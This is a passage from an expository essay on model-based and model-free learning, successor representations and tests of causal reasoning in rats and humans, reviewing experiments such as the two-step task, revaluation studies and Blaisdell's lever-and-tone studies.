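Akam and colleagues found in simulations that planning brings no more reward in this task than a simple model-free strategy. A model-based program with the best possible settings won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free program on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random throughout. People who plan in this task are therefore making an extra effort without winning more, and animals are less likely to make that effort.

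Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simplified version, like those researchers were adapting for animals. Common transitions occur 80 per cent of the time, and each second-stage state offers only one option. One state gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap from time to time. The model-based program received a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free program on 59.4 per cent.

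But in this version the model-free program also seemed to be planning. It repeated its choice more often after common wins and rare losses than after rare wins and common losses, although it had no information about which transitions were rare. The confounder is the program's existing preference for the better first option. The program tends to choose that option, which mostly leads to common wins and rare losses, and then repeats the choice because of the same preference. Akam and colleagues showed that the apparent planning disappears if the analysis accounts for whether the choice was the better one. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small changes to the task can make purely model-free programs look model-based.

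Two other strategies are harder to detect. Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" program uses how the last trial ended as a signal for what to do next. With the coloured screens, it learns four rules by trial and error: after a win on red choose A, after a loss on red choose B, after a win on blue choose B, and after a loss on blue choose A. These rules give the model-based response in every row of the table, although the program stores nothing about where A and B lead.

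The other program, "latent-state", infers from recent wins and losses which screen is currently the good one, and has a fixed response for each possibility. It resembles the hidden-cause learners that Gershman means when he writes about causal models. In one respect it has learned more about the environment than the planner, because it represents the hidden condition that determines where the rewards are. But it doesn't compute the value of A and B from what they lead to. Both programs won more often than the ordinary model-free ones, so a well-trained animal would have reason to adopt such a strategy.

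Strategies of this kind depend on repetition. Over hundreds of trials, a person can learn that a win on blue is a good reason to choose B. Adams and Dickinson's rats couldn't learn such a strategy, because they came to dislike the pellets only once and were then tested on the lever without any further reward. The older test yields less data, but it's better evidence that the learner has stored what its action leads to.

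### What people believe about the task

The two-step task can also make a planner look model-free. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that many people who seem partly model-free are planning with a wrong model. They explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they came to this view by accident. In an experiment on habits, they found negative effects of reward that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, and concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task.

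They then rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects. In one version, the player is a musician who travels by magic carpet to one of two mountains, and the story gives a reason why some trips end at the wrong mountain. In a poster with almost the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported a median model-based weight of 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with a similar story about spaceships. The median was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people and abstract instructions.

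They also simulated planners with mistaken beliefs. One learned quickly after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2). In the example above, a win after a common transition would put A ahead by 0.16 for this planner, while a win after a rare one would put B ahead by only 0.04. Averaged over both kinds of trial, winning seems to encourage repetition, which is supposed to indicate a model-free learner, so the standard analysis classed this planner as a hybrid.

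The spaceship data suggest that something similar happens in people. The same first choice could be shown with different pictures, and a win had about as large an effect on the next trial when the pictures changed as when they stayed the same. If people had simply attached value to the pictures, a win should have had less effect when the pictures changed.

Misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the apparently model-free behaviour but not all of it, and how much is still unsettled. When other researchers gave 59 people the carpet instructions, they again found a mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour, even after excluding those who had failed questions about the task. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) also reports the usual mixture, with an average model-based weight of 0.63.

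The claim that model-based learning produces a causal model is about learning, but experimenters usually explain how the two-step task works before participants start. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) had people play a simplified version without this explanation. The participants behaved in a model-free way at first, and only a minority became model-based through experience. Model-based choice increased sharply once the experimenters explained the structure. So much of what looks like a learned model in two-step experiments may have come from the instructions.

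Failing the test is also weak evidence that a learner has no model. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found signs in people's hand movements that they knew the structure of a task even when they didn't use it to choose. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no model-based planning in a two-step task among either patients with brain damage or healthy participants, though all the groups chose better than chance. But a board game that requires looking further ahead showed that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex planned less deeply. People may also plan only when there is something to gain. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *When models matter*, where they argue that the demands of the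 environment guide which kind of control people use.

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn questioned the practice of classifying behaviour as either model-based or model-free. They warned against assuming that each algorithm corresponds to a process in the mind. Behaviour that doesn't fit the model-based algorithm may reflect memory, attention or a mistaken belief about the task rather than a model-free system.

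In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) used a language model to write and revise hundreds of candidate models of 548 people's choices in the two-step task. They scored each model on how well it predicted the choices of people left out of the search, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. A simplified model-free model scored 257.9, and a simplified hybrid, which adds planning, scored 255.2. The models that the search produced scored about 221, whether it started from the model-free model or the hybrid. Both standard models therefore leave out a good deal of what people do, since adding planning improved the score by less than 3 points and the new models improved it by more than 30.

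Planning still plays a part in this account. In the runs that Kwon and colleagues report in detail, people with higher IQ scores gave more weight to model-based values and older people gave less, as earlier research had found, though the correlations were small (between 0.12 and 0.23 in size). In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) also found that very small neural networks predicted the choices of 1,961 people better than the standard models did.

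### Learning between choices

A learner can also combine the two methods. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990, the program chooses every action using a model-free table and uses a model to train the table between actions. It picks a state and action from memory, predicts what would follow using the model, and then applies the ordinary Q-learning update as if the predicted outcome had really happened.

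In the lever example, the model-free learner found box 1 empty and then needed three real pulls of the left lever before it switched to the right one. A Dyna learner can simulate those three pulls instead. If it has time to finish them before it returns to the levers, it will choose the right lever immediately, as a planner would. If it's interrupted after two, it will still go left.

Gershman, Markman and Otto used a revaluation test to look for this kind of learning in people. Participants first learned that option A led to a green screen and option B to a blue one. They then made only first-stage choices, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1. Next they made only second-stage choices and found that the green screen paid at most 2 cents and the blue one up to 25. In the final phase they chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned.

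Over two steps, B was now worth up to 26 cents and A at most 4. But only the first choice counted in the final phase, so a planner who understood this should have stayed with A. A purely model-free learner should also have stayed with A, because it had never experienced a first choice followed by one of the new rewards. A Dyna learner should have shifted towards B, because replay during the second-stage phase would have raised B's stored value, which doesn't depend on how many steps will count later. In some conditions, participants also had to count high-pitched tones, which makes mental simulation harder.

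| Experiment and condition | Chose B at first | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1: counting while learning the new rewards | 11% | 41% |
| 2: 30 learning trials, no counting | 12% | 53% |
| 2: 30 learning trials, counting | 13% | 33% |
| 2: 50 learning trials, no counting | 11% | 45% |
| 2: 50 learning trials, counting | 10% | 54% |
| 3: counting, then no rest | 12% | 40% |
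| 3: counting, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4A: no counting | 17% | 55% |
| 4A: counting during the final choices | 12% | 46% |
| 4B: no counting, clearer instructions | 10% | 46% |
| 4B: counting during the final choices, clearer instructions | 8% | 48% |

People shifted towards B in every condition. Counting during the learning phase reduced the shift, but extra trials or a rest made up for it. People only listened to piano music during the rest, so they learned nothing new about the rewards. Counting during the final choices made no significant difference, which suggests that people had already revised their preferences by then.

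Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have been planning two steps ahead because they misunderstood the last phase. This would explain the first experiment, since people who were counting also learned the new rewards less well. It is less consistent with the fourth, where counting should have disrupted any planning at the moment of choice. Experiment 4B used clearer instructions, which stated that earnings didn't depend on second-stage choices, and the result was much the same.

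A more basic worry is that most of the final figures are close to 50 per cent, as they would be if people had become confused and chose at random. Confusion wouldn't explain why rest increased the shift, but the key differences in experiments 1 and 3 only just reached statistical significance.

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, included a control for this. Their 24 participants played a thief looking for money in buildings. They learned each building's two-stage layout, then revisited only the second-stage rooms, and finally made the first choice again four times without feedback. In half of the buildings, the rewards in the rooms had changed so that the other first choice was now better. Participants switched in those buildings, but their choices didn't shift where the average rewards had stayed the same.

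The experiment also measured brain activity during three 30-second rests while people were relearning the rooms. The first-stage picture was a face and the second-stage pictures were scenes, or the other way round. A program trained on separate scans could identify from brain activity which category a person was seeing or imagining. People didn't see the first-stage picture during relearning, so signs of its category during a rest suggested that they were thinking back to the first choice.

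Where the rewards had changed, people with more of this activity were more likely to switch afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.54). The control buildings showed no such relation (−0.13). Activity for the second-stage category didn't significantly predict switching either, although people had just been looking at those pictures. The activity that did predict switching was strongest in the first rest, when the new rewards were most surprising, and then declined. This pattern would be expected if the brain prioritizes replaying events that bear on a surprise, as some efficient versions of Dyna do.

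A correlation of this kind in 24 people is suggestive at best. The scans could detect faces or scenes in general but not a particular sequence of events, so people may have been deliberately working out their next move instead of replaying old ones. Either way, they combined what they knew about the first choice with the new rewards before they had to choose. Momennejad and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes do this at the moment of choice, or as soon as they learn of a new reward. Stored experience of this kind also influences how people feel about their options. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), people whose choices were more model-based also gave their options ratings that depended more on the model, though the correlation was only 0.31.

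### What a learner needs in order to pass

A well-designed reward revaluation rules out pure caching of values. Adams and Dickinson's rats must have stored a link between the lever and the pellets, whether they used it at the lever or earlier, in replay. Gershman and colleagues conclude from experiments like these that rats can "reason about the causal effects of their actions", which seems to go further than the evidence.

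Consider a rat that has watched the timer box for a long time and goes to the tray whenever the light comes on. If the experimenter makes the food repellent, the rat will stay where it is the next time it sees the light. It passes the test, but it would pass in the same way if the light really did release the food. It only needs to expect food after the light and have an up-to-date value for food. Before the food was made repellent, the same rat might still have run to the tray after switching the light on itself.

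A learner can pass this test even if its transition probabilities are wrong about the effects of its own actions. A program that plans with the shop manager's records could recompute its values as soon as the price of the goods changed, but its probabilities would still be confounded. For a rat that does its own pressing, the stored probabilities are probably right, but we infer this from Schulte and Poupart's lemma rather than from the rat's response to devaluation.

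Learners can form usable links between events without taking any action. In *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, people and mice first heard sounds that were each followed by a particular visual cue. They later learned that some of the visual cues came before a reward. When they then heard the sounds alone, both species could anticipate the reward, although no sound had ever been followed by one. The sounds didn't cause the rewards, and the learners didn't need to assume that they did.

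Changing a reward gives the learner a new goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues showed that a transition model is enough to adapt to such a change, but often the learner needs less. With a successor representation, the lever learner would know that the left lever leads to both the red room and box 1, but not that it reaches the box through the room. It could still multiply the expected visits to box 1 by the box's new value of zero and choose the right lever at once. *Predictive representations* points out that the results from rats with brain damage also fit this explanation. If the dorsomedial striatum held values computed from a successor representation and the dorsolateral striatum held cached ones, damage to the first would abolish the response to devaluation and damage to the second would preserve it, even if neither region held a one-step model.

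## Does a learner store single steps or long-run predictions?

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is the main alternative to storing the separate steps. Its entry for states s and s' is the expected discounted number of visits to s' after s:

M(s,s') = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s') | s₀ = s].

Here sₜ is the state t steps after the start, and 1(sₜ = s') equals 1 when that state is s' and 0 otherwise. E stands for the expected value. The sum starts at t = 0, so each state counts its own visit once. To value a state, the learner multiplies the expected visits to every state by the reward there and adds up the results:

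V(s) = Σ M(s,s') R(s'), or V = MR for short.

A planner with a one-step model has to combine single-step predictions each time it makes a choice. The successor representation avoids this by storing long-run predictions, but storing them takes memory. An environment with 1,000 states needs a table with a million entries.

In the lever example, with no discounting, the table looks like this once the learner knows its way around. (Each lever counts as a state, and the columns for the levers themselves are left out.)

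| Starting from | Red room | Blue room | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right lever | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red room | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The left lever is worth 1 × 10 = 10, and its value falls to 0 as soon as the learner records in R that box 1 is empty.

The learner can build the table without ever storing a single step. After moving from s to s', it adjusts the whole row for s:

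M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s',·) − M(s,·)],

where 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for s and zeros elsewhere. This is the model-free update with visits in place of rewards, and it has the same weakness. Suppose α = 0.5 and each state at first predicts only itself. Over the first three trips to the left, the lever's expected visits to box 1 go from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5. The Q-learner's estimate for the same lever went from 0 to 2.5 to 5.

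### Swapping the corridors

In a transition revaluation, the two rooms swap corridors, and the learner discovers this only by being put in the rooms. It soon corrects the rows for the rooms, but the rows for the levers don't change, because the rule updates only the row of the state the learner has just left. The learner therefore still values the levers at 10 and 2, as a model-free learner would, although the correct values are now 2 and 10.

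Further experience corrects the mistake poorly. Each pull of the left lever halves the remaining error, so the lever's value falls to 6, then 4, then 3. It approaches 2, the learner's estimate for the right lever, but never reaches it, so the learner will keep pulling the left lever forever unless it explores. A single exploratory pull of the right lever would raise that lever's value to 6.

In the meantime the table contradicts itself. According to its first row, the left lever leads to the red room and to box 1, but according to the third row the red room leads only to box 2. The algebra brings this out nicely. If T is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the learner's policy, and I is the identity matrix, then a correct M satisfies

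M = I + γTM, so M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Running the calculation backwards gives T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. Before the swap, this recovers every one-step transition probability from the long-run table, so the successor representation does contain the steps, in the same sense that Richens and colleagues' agents contain a model. After the swap, the same calculation gives a probability of −1 for going from the left lever to box 2, so the half-corrected table doesn't describe any possible environment.

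Edward Tolman's detour task is the same test in a maze, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* reports a simulation of it. The program first explores the maze at random and then learns the shortest path from the start to a reward. A barrier is then placed on that path, and the program learns about it only by being put down beside it. When returned to the start, a learner that builds M by the rule above heads straight for the barrier, while a planner with a one-step model goes around it. This failure doesn't depend on the learning rate or any other setting. Some early experiments suggest that animals can make such detours, which is evidence against their having only this simple kind of successor representation.

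### Watching pictures

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments designed to distinguish the two kinds of storage in people. In the first, 58 people each played 20 games. Each game began with two sequences of three pictures, and each sequence ended in a different reward. Participants didn't control which picture came next and only reported whether each one was a face, a scene or an object, which showed that they were paying attention. Then they rated, on a continuous scale, which of the two starting pictures led to more reward.

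In the next phase, the sequences began with the middle pictures. In eight games, the rewards at the two ends had changed places. In eight others, the two middle pictures now led to each other's endings, and in four control games nothing changed. Finally, people had up to 20 seconds to re-rate the first pictures, which they hadn't seen since the change.

The measure was how far the ratings moved towards whichever first picture was now better. They moved further when the rewards changed than when the transitions changed (t(57) = 2.89), but they still moved much further after changed transitions than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05). They didn't move significantly in the control games, so forgetting can't explain the result. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, give the average scores as 0.52 for rewards and 0.45 for transitions, where 0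 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal.

Neither single-step planning nor a successor representation explains these numbers on its own. Someone who planned with single steps would adjust equally well to both changes after learning them. Someone who relied only on a successor representation would adjust fully to the change in rewards and not at all to the change in transitions. Adding a model-free component to the planner doesn't explain the numbers either, because it would lower both scores by the same proportion. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture of single-step planning and the successor representation.

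The mixture must have been mostly planning, however. If a person's rating is a weighted average of planning and the successor representation, the successor representation contributes nothing to the transition score, and the weight on planning is the ratio of the two scores, 0.45/0.52, or about 87 per cent. The calculation is crude, but it shows that the experiment found a modest bias in people who were generally good at linking one step to the next.

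Response times also fit the mixture. People took longer to answer after transitions changed than after rewards changed (t(57) = 2.08), as they might if they planned more when their stored predictions were out of date.

### A box nobody opens

A simpler explanation for the gap is that people learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. A planner that learned this way would do worse after a change in transitions, even without a successor representation. To address this, the second experiment added a third kind of change, policy revaluation, in which new rewards make a different choice best at an intermediate state.

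Suppose the blue room also contains a box 3, which has always been empty. The learner has stopped opening it, so its expected number of visits to box 3 after the right lever is about 0. Then, in the blue room, it opens box 3 and finds a reward worth 20. The learner with the successor representation now values the right lever at 1 × 2 + 0 × 20 = 2 and keeps going left. A planner computes that opening box 3 is now the best action in the blue room, so it values the right lever at 20.

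The corridors have not changed here, and the learner had to learn only about a reward, so a slow learning rate for transitions can't be the cause. If slow transition learning were the whole problem, people should do as well here as when a familiar reward changes.

Momennejad and colleagues turned this into a game in which people moved through the rooms of a castle. From the first room they chose between two others, each leading to rooms with rewards. Of the 115 people recruited, 88 learned the best choices in all four games. Each game had a different kind of change, which people learned about over nine trials without returning to the first room. They then made a single choice there.

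The odds that people switched to the newly better choice were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. Transition and policy revaluation didn't differ significantly from each other, and all three conditions produced more switching than the control. People thus had similar trouble with policy and transition revaluation, although policy revaluation required them to learn only about a reward.

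That is good evidence against unequal learning rates in this experiment, but weaker evidence for a successor representation, because policy revaluation is also harder for a planner. A planner has to reconsider only its first choice after an ordinary change of reward, but after a policy revaluation it must first work out that its second choice should change, which a hasty planner might miss.

### Memories that arrive out of date

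Giallanza and colleagues explain the first experiment differently, using a program that stores no table of transitions for either single steps or long runs. It stores a separate memory of each picture it is shown, together with the reward and a fading trace of earlier pictures. To estimate the value of a first picture, it retrieves a matching memory, adds the retrieved picture to its current trace, uses the new trace to retrieve another memory, and so on, adding up the rewards.

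Suppose the original sequence was picture 1, picture 3, picture 5, and picture 3 now leads to picture 6. When the program has moved from picture 1 to picture 3, its trace contains both. The old memory of picture 5 also has traces of both, but the new memory of picture 6 has a trace only of picture 3, because the second phase left out picture 1. The old memory therefore matches slightly better, and the program sometimes recalls the wrong ending. When only the rewards change, picture 5 still follows picture 3. Seeing picture 5 again also brings back its earlier trace, so the program can easily reach the memory of the new reward from picture 1.

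The program scored 0.52 for rewards and 0.34 for transitions. This gap was in the same direction as in people but more than twice as large. Giallanza and colleagues simulated only the experiment in which people watched, so it's unclear how their program would perform on policy revaluation. Still, the simulation shows that a gap between reward and transition revaluation can arise without a stored successor representation. People may instead go through the steps one at a time and sometimes remember a step that no longer holds.

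Old memories can also be useful. If picture 3 starts leading to picture 5 again, a learner that kept its earlier memories can recover quickly, while one that overwrote its transition table has to relearn the step.

### Drinks in a bar, cash in an apartment

The argument from policy revaluation became much weaker in October 2026. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-risk drinkers rely more than low-risk drinkers on the successor representation, which can produce a subtle kind of habit. The study tested 520 people online, half from each group. Some searched a virtual bar for their favourite drinks, and others searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash.

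Each environment had ten states and four paths through it. People first made 24 trips from the start, and had to take each path once in the first four. They then made nine trips that began partway through, where they could discover what had changed. Finally, they chose a path from the start five times, without finding out whether they were right.

The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment were far better at adjusting to changed rewards than to changed transitions. After the transitions changed, they were no more likely to switch paths than people in the control condition were to switch by mistake (odds ratio 1.30, p = 0.86). This looks like a purer successor representation than Momennejad and colleagues had found, but people also did about as well at policy revaluation as at reward revaluation. An ordinary successor representation can't explain that, because they had hardly ever taken the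 path that became the best one, apart from the trip they were forced to make.

The overall pattern was similar across all 520 people, although as a group they adjusted somewhat to changed transitions. This pattern is expected of a planner that learns rewards quickly and transitions slowly, an explanation the castle experiment seemed to have ruled out. A simulated planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions reproduced the main results.

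Musial and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which people form a successor representation for a policy that chooses at random. The forced trips may have encouraged this because they covered every path equally. In the lever example, such a learner would expect that after reaching the blue room, it would open box 2 half the time and box 3 the other half. When box 3 turns out to hold 20, the right lever becomes worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, which is more than the left lever's 10, so the learner switches. It would still fail to adjust to a swap of the corridors. It could also get a policy revaluation wrong. If box 3 held 15, the learner would value the right lever at only 8.5 and stay with the left.

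A reduced version of this model, which stores expected visits only to a few important states, fitted the choices somewhat better than the planner with unequal learning rates. When Musial and colleagues combined each with a model-free component, the reduced model averaged 125.8 across the full sample and the planner averaged 130.9 (lower is better). The standard error of each average was about 2.3, so the advantage is small. Musial and colleagues chose these alternatives only after seeing that the models they had planned to test didn't fit.

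They also point to response times. Low-risk drinkers in the apartment took about 529 milliseconds to respond after changed transitions, compared with 576 after changed rewards and 596 after policy revaluation. Someone planning step by step should not respond faster after changed transitions. But people who had not learned the new transitions would have no reason to hesitate, so the faster responses seem compatible with slow learning too. People in Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment did adjust to changed transitions, and they responded more slowly after them.

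More practice that begins partway through the environment could distinguish the two explanations. A planner that learns transitions slowly would gradually get better at choosing from the start. A learner with a successor representation would not, because this practice doesn't change the row of predictions it stores for the start state.

High-risk drinkers didn't use the successor representation more than low-risk drinkers. Both groups showed a smaller gap between reward and transition revaluation in the bar than in the apartment. Musial and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on model-free learning in the bar.

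### What a rat's route adds to its map

The random-policy model changes something that matters a good deal for the causal question. An ordinary successor representation depends on what the learner usually does. One can see this in the one-step table from which it follows:

T(s,s') = Σ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. The 0 for box 3 came from π. The box was as easy to open as ever, and the learner simply wasn't in the habit of opening it.

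Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, argue that this dependence explains why rats' gains from exploring an unrewarded maze (latent learning) depend on how they explore it. In a 1946 experiment, rats whose daily exploration ended at the place where food would later appear learned the route faster than rats that explored for as long but were taken out from anywhere in the maze. Rats that hadn't explored at all learned slowest. In a 1982 water maze experiment, some rats were repeatedly put on a platform in the wrong place. When they later had to find the right place, they started out slower than rats new to the pool but soon overtook them.

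Menezes and colleagues simulated exploration of this kind in a ten-by-ten grid and in a maze like Tolman's. Their program, which learned a successor representation with a neural network, made 50 trips without reward and then 50 with reward. It learned fastest when the unrewarded trips ended at the future goal, because its expected visits already resembled those of a program trained with reward. A second program, which learned values by replaying its experiences, didn't show these differences.

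One-way doors had a similar effect. They kept the simulated animal from turning back, so it explored toward the goal. Only the first program still benefited from this after the doors were removed.

The simulations match the experiments only in broad outline, and one feature of the program may have helped produce that match. When exploration ended at a fixed place, the program repeatedly replayed staying there, to imitate the time real rats spent confined in the goal box. This raised the expected number of future visits to that place from every other place. Menezes and colleagues found that learning was poor without this replay. Still, if rats learn in this way, their tables partly record their own movements during exploration, so two rats could have different tables for the same maze.

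A learner's knowledge of what causes what in the maze should not depend on the policy it follows. Under the conditions of Schulte and Poupart's lemma, the learner will estimate the same P(s'|s,a) under any policy, but its successor representation will change with its policy even when the maze stays the same.

A defender of the successor representation can reply that M still correctly gives the effects of one kind of intervention, going to a state and then carrying on as usual. In Rezende and colleagues' terms, M is causally correct for a very small set of interventions, which excludes changing one's later choices. The learner can also keep a table of state-and-action pairs, from which it can recover the single-step probabilities for every action it has tried. It then has the information about the environment, but has to separate that information from its own habits before using it for a new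 plan.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes two ways it could do so. In the first, the learner also stores the single steps and recomputes M before each choice. This solves the detour problem, but the learner still fails at policy revaluation if it computes M from its old habits. In the second, the learner replays past steps between choices and assumes each time that it will next do whatever now looks best. With 10,000 replayed steps, a simulated learner passed all three tests. With too few, it could still adjust to a new reward, but not to a barrier or to a reason for changing its habits.

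### Links without causes

A one-step model is also a better candidate for a causal model because its entries, like the factors of a causal graph, can change separately. Swapping the corridors alters only the rows for the two rooms. In a successor representation, the same swap also makes the rows for every earlier state wrong. Passing a transition revaluation test is therefore better evidence that a learner represents its environment as separate links than passing a reward revaluation test.

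But those links need not be causal. In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, a computer displayed the pictures in a fixed order, and no picture caused the next. If somebody had covered up the first picture, the second would have appeared anyway. People had seen that picture 3 follows picture 1 and that picture 6 now follows picture 3, and they succeeded by combining the two. They didn't need to know what would happen if they put picture 3 on the screen themselves.

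Someone could pass the same test with the timer box. Suppose a bell always rings just before the light comes on. If a person watches this and then learns that the light now comes before water instead of food, they will expect water when the bell next rings. They have changed one link and drawn the right conclusion about an earlier event. But if they then turn on the light by hand and expect water just as confidently, they are making the same mistake as before, with water in place of food.

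In the castle and the apartment, people's own choices determined where they went next, so what they learned about those choices was causal in the modest sense. That knowledge didn't make them good at using single steps. The people who only watched pictures adjusted to new transitions almost as well as to new rewards, whereas the low-risk drinkers who chose every move in the apartment hardly adjusted to new transitions at all. The apartment was larger and people met the change only a few times, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether acting helps or hinders. But people can evidently know what their actions cause without being able to chain one step to the next, or chain steps without that knowledge.

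## Do animals distinguish causing an event from seeing it?

The person who switches on the light by hand and then expects water is treating an event they caused as if they had only seen it. Revaluation tests can't detect this mistake because they change what an event leads to or what its outcome is worth. Detecting it requires a test that keeps both the same and changes how the event comes about.

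In the timer box, the test compares a light that comes on by itself with one that the rat has switched on. A rat that has learned only that light is linked to food will run to the tray both times. A rat that takes the light as a sign of the hidden timer has reason to run only when the light comes on by itself. The test has to come early, because any rat will eventually learn that the lights it switches on are poor signs of food.

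### A lever that sounds a tone

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, gave rats a switch of this kind. For six days the rats only observed. Each day a tone followed a light four times, sugar solution followed the light four times, and a noise accompanied the sugar four times. (The tone and the noise swapped roles for some rats, and a clicking sound sometimes replaced the light.) The light was meant to look like a common cause of the tone and the sugar, just as the timer causes both light and food, and the noise was meant to look like a direct cause of the sugar.

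Then a lever appeared in the chamber. Each time one rat pressed it, the tone sounded at the same moment in that rat's chamber and in a neighbouring one, where a second rat heard it without having caused it. Neither rat got any sugar. The next day the rats swapped roles and the noise replaced the tone.

Rats put their noses into the feeder less often during a tone they had produced than during one they only heard (F(1,21) = 5.12, p < 0.05). Whether they had produced the noise made no significant difference. A rat that understood the causal relations would behave this way. A tone it produced itself is no evidence that the light has been on, and therefore no evidence of sugar. But if the noise causes sugar to arrive, it should do so however the noise starts. When no sound was playing, the rats visited the feeder about equally often in all conditions.

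The statistical evidence is thin, though. Five of the 32 rats had not learned to look for sugar after the light, and equipment failures lost the data from four more. The crucial comparison, whether pressing the lever mattered more for the tone than for the noise, only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05).

In a second experiment, some rats saw the light before the tone, others heard the tone before the light, and all then learned that sugar follows the light. The second group had thus learned a chain from tone to light to sugar. If these rats took the chain as causal, they should look for sugar even after making the tone themselves, because their tone should cause the light, which should cause the sugar.

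While the tone was playing, rats searched less if they had produced it, and the order they had learned made no significant difference. The predicted difference appeared only from 10 to 20 seconds after the tone ended. Then, rats that had learned the light as a common cause searched less after their own tones (F(1,35) = 11.55, p < 0.01), and rats that had learned the chain did not. This is the right period for the chain, in which sugar should arrive ten seconds after the tone ends, but it is late for the common-cause rats. They had learned that the tone and the sugar each come straight after the light, so they should have expected sugar during the tone.

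The tone and the sugar had never occurred together, so it is odd that these rats searched for sugar after the tone at all. A rat that tracked exactly which events occurred together would have taken the tone as a sign that no sugar was coming. Perhaps the tone reminded them of the light, and the light reminded them of sugar. This chain of associations requires no knowledge of causes, but it should produce just as much searching when a rat makes the tone itself. The rats searched less after tones they made, so Blaisdell and colleagues concluded in *Causal reasoning in rats* that the associative theories of the time could not explain their results.

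### Whether actions have a special status

If a rat searches less because it knows of another cause for the tone, that cause need not be its own action. In *Associative analyses of reasoning-like behaviour in rats*, Burgess (2012) gives the example of a wet window. Someone who sees it may infer that it is raining and bring in the washing. If they know that a sprinkler is spraying the window, they should leave the washing out, whether or not they turned the sprinkler on.

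Leising, Wong, Waldmann and Blaisdell (2008) tested this by presenting an unfamiliar signal just before the sound, in place of a lever press. The signal did not reduce searching. They concluded that actions have a special status because an animal can assume that its own action is independent of whatever else is happening, while an unfamiliar signal might itself be an effect of the sound's usual cause. They allowed that an animal could treat an outside event the same way as its own action once it had learned that the event reliably produces the sound.

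An animal can reasonably assume this, since Schulte and Poupart's lemma also requires that nothing hidden from the learner influences its action. But Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions*, suggest that the difference between lever and signal may instead reflect how noticeable the stimuli were.

People perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than two outside events separated by the same interval. Burgess tested whether rats do too. If so, rats should look for food sooner after a press than after a signal when food follows each with the same delay. Three experiments found no sign of this.

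### Competing responses

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *“Causal reasoning” in rats*, argued that being at the lever instead of the feeder could by itself explain why rats search for food less after pressing a lever to produce a tone. They repeated both kinds of experiment and recorded what the rats did with the lever during the sounds. Rats visited the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more during the sound.

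Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In their first experiment, rats that produced the tone pressed the lever 21 times on average, and rats that only heard it pressed 19 times. They also pointed out that when the lever produced the noise, rats had no trouble pressing it and then searching the feeder. But total presses don't show how often the rats pressed during the tone, and the lever data from the second experiment were lost to a programming error.

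Competing responses explain why a rat might search less after any sound it produces, but not why the reduction should be limited to sounds that share a cause with food. Dwyer and colleagues did not find that limit in their own data, so they couldn't test whether competing responses could explain it, which Dwyer and Burgess call unfortunate in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* (2011). They also accept that competition doesn't rule out causal reasoning. For example, someone turning on a sprinkler in front of the house can't bring in the washing at the back at the same time, but may still know that there is no need to.

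In *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012) therefore tried to reduce the competition. In their first experiment, the lever withdrew from the chamber as soon as the rat pressed it. The 32 rats still searched less after producing the sound, but equally so whether they had learned a common cause or a chain. The withdrawing lever may itself have distracted them.

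In the second experiment, the rats first learned that pressing a lever produced the sound. This should have made the lever a better alternative explanation for the sound, so rats that had learned a common cause should have searched even less. Instead, the reduction in searching disappeared, both for the familiar lever and for a new one. The sound still made the rats search more than usual in every condition, so they hadn't simply lost interest.

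The third experiment replaced the lever with two lights, only one of which had regularly come before the sound. A rat that reasoned about causes should search less when the sound followed that light, since the light would explain the sound. Rats that had learned a common cause instead searched more.

### What a rat does just before it presses

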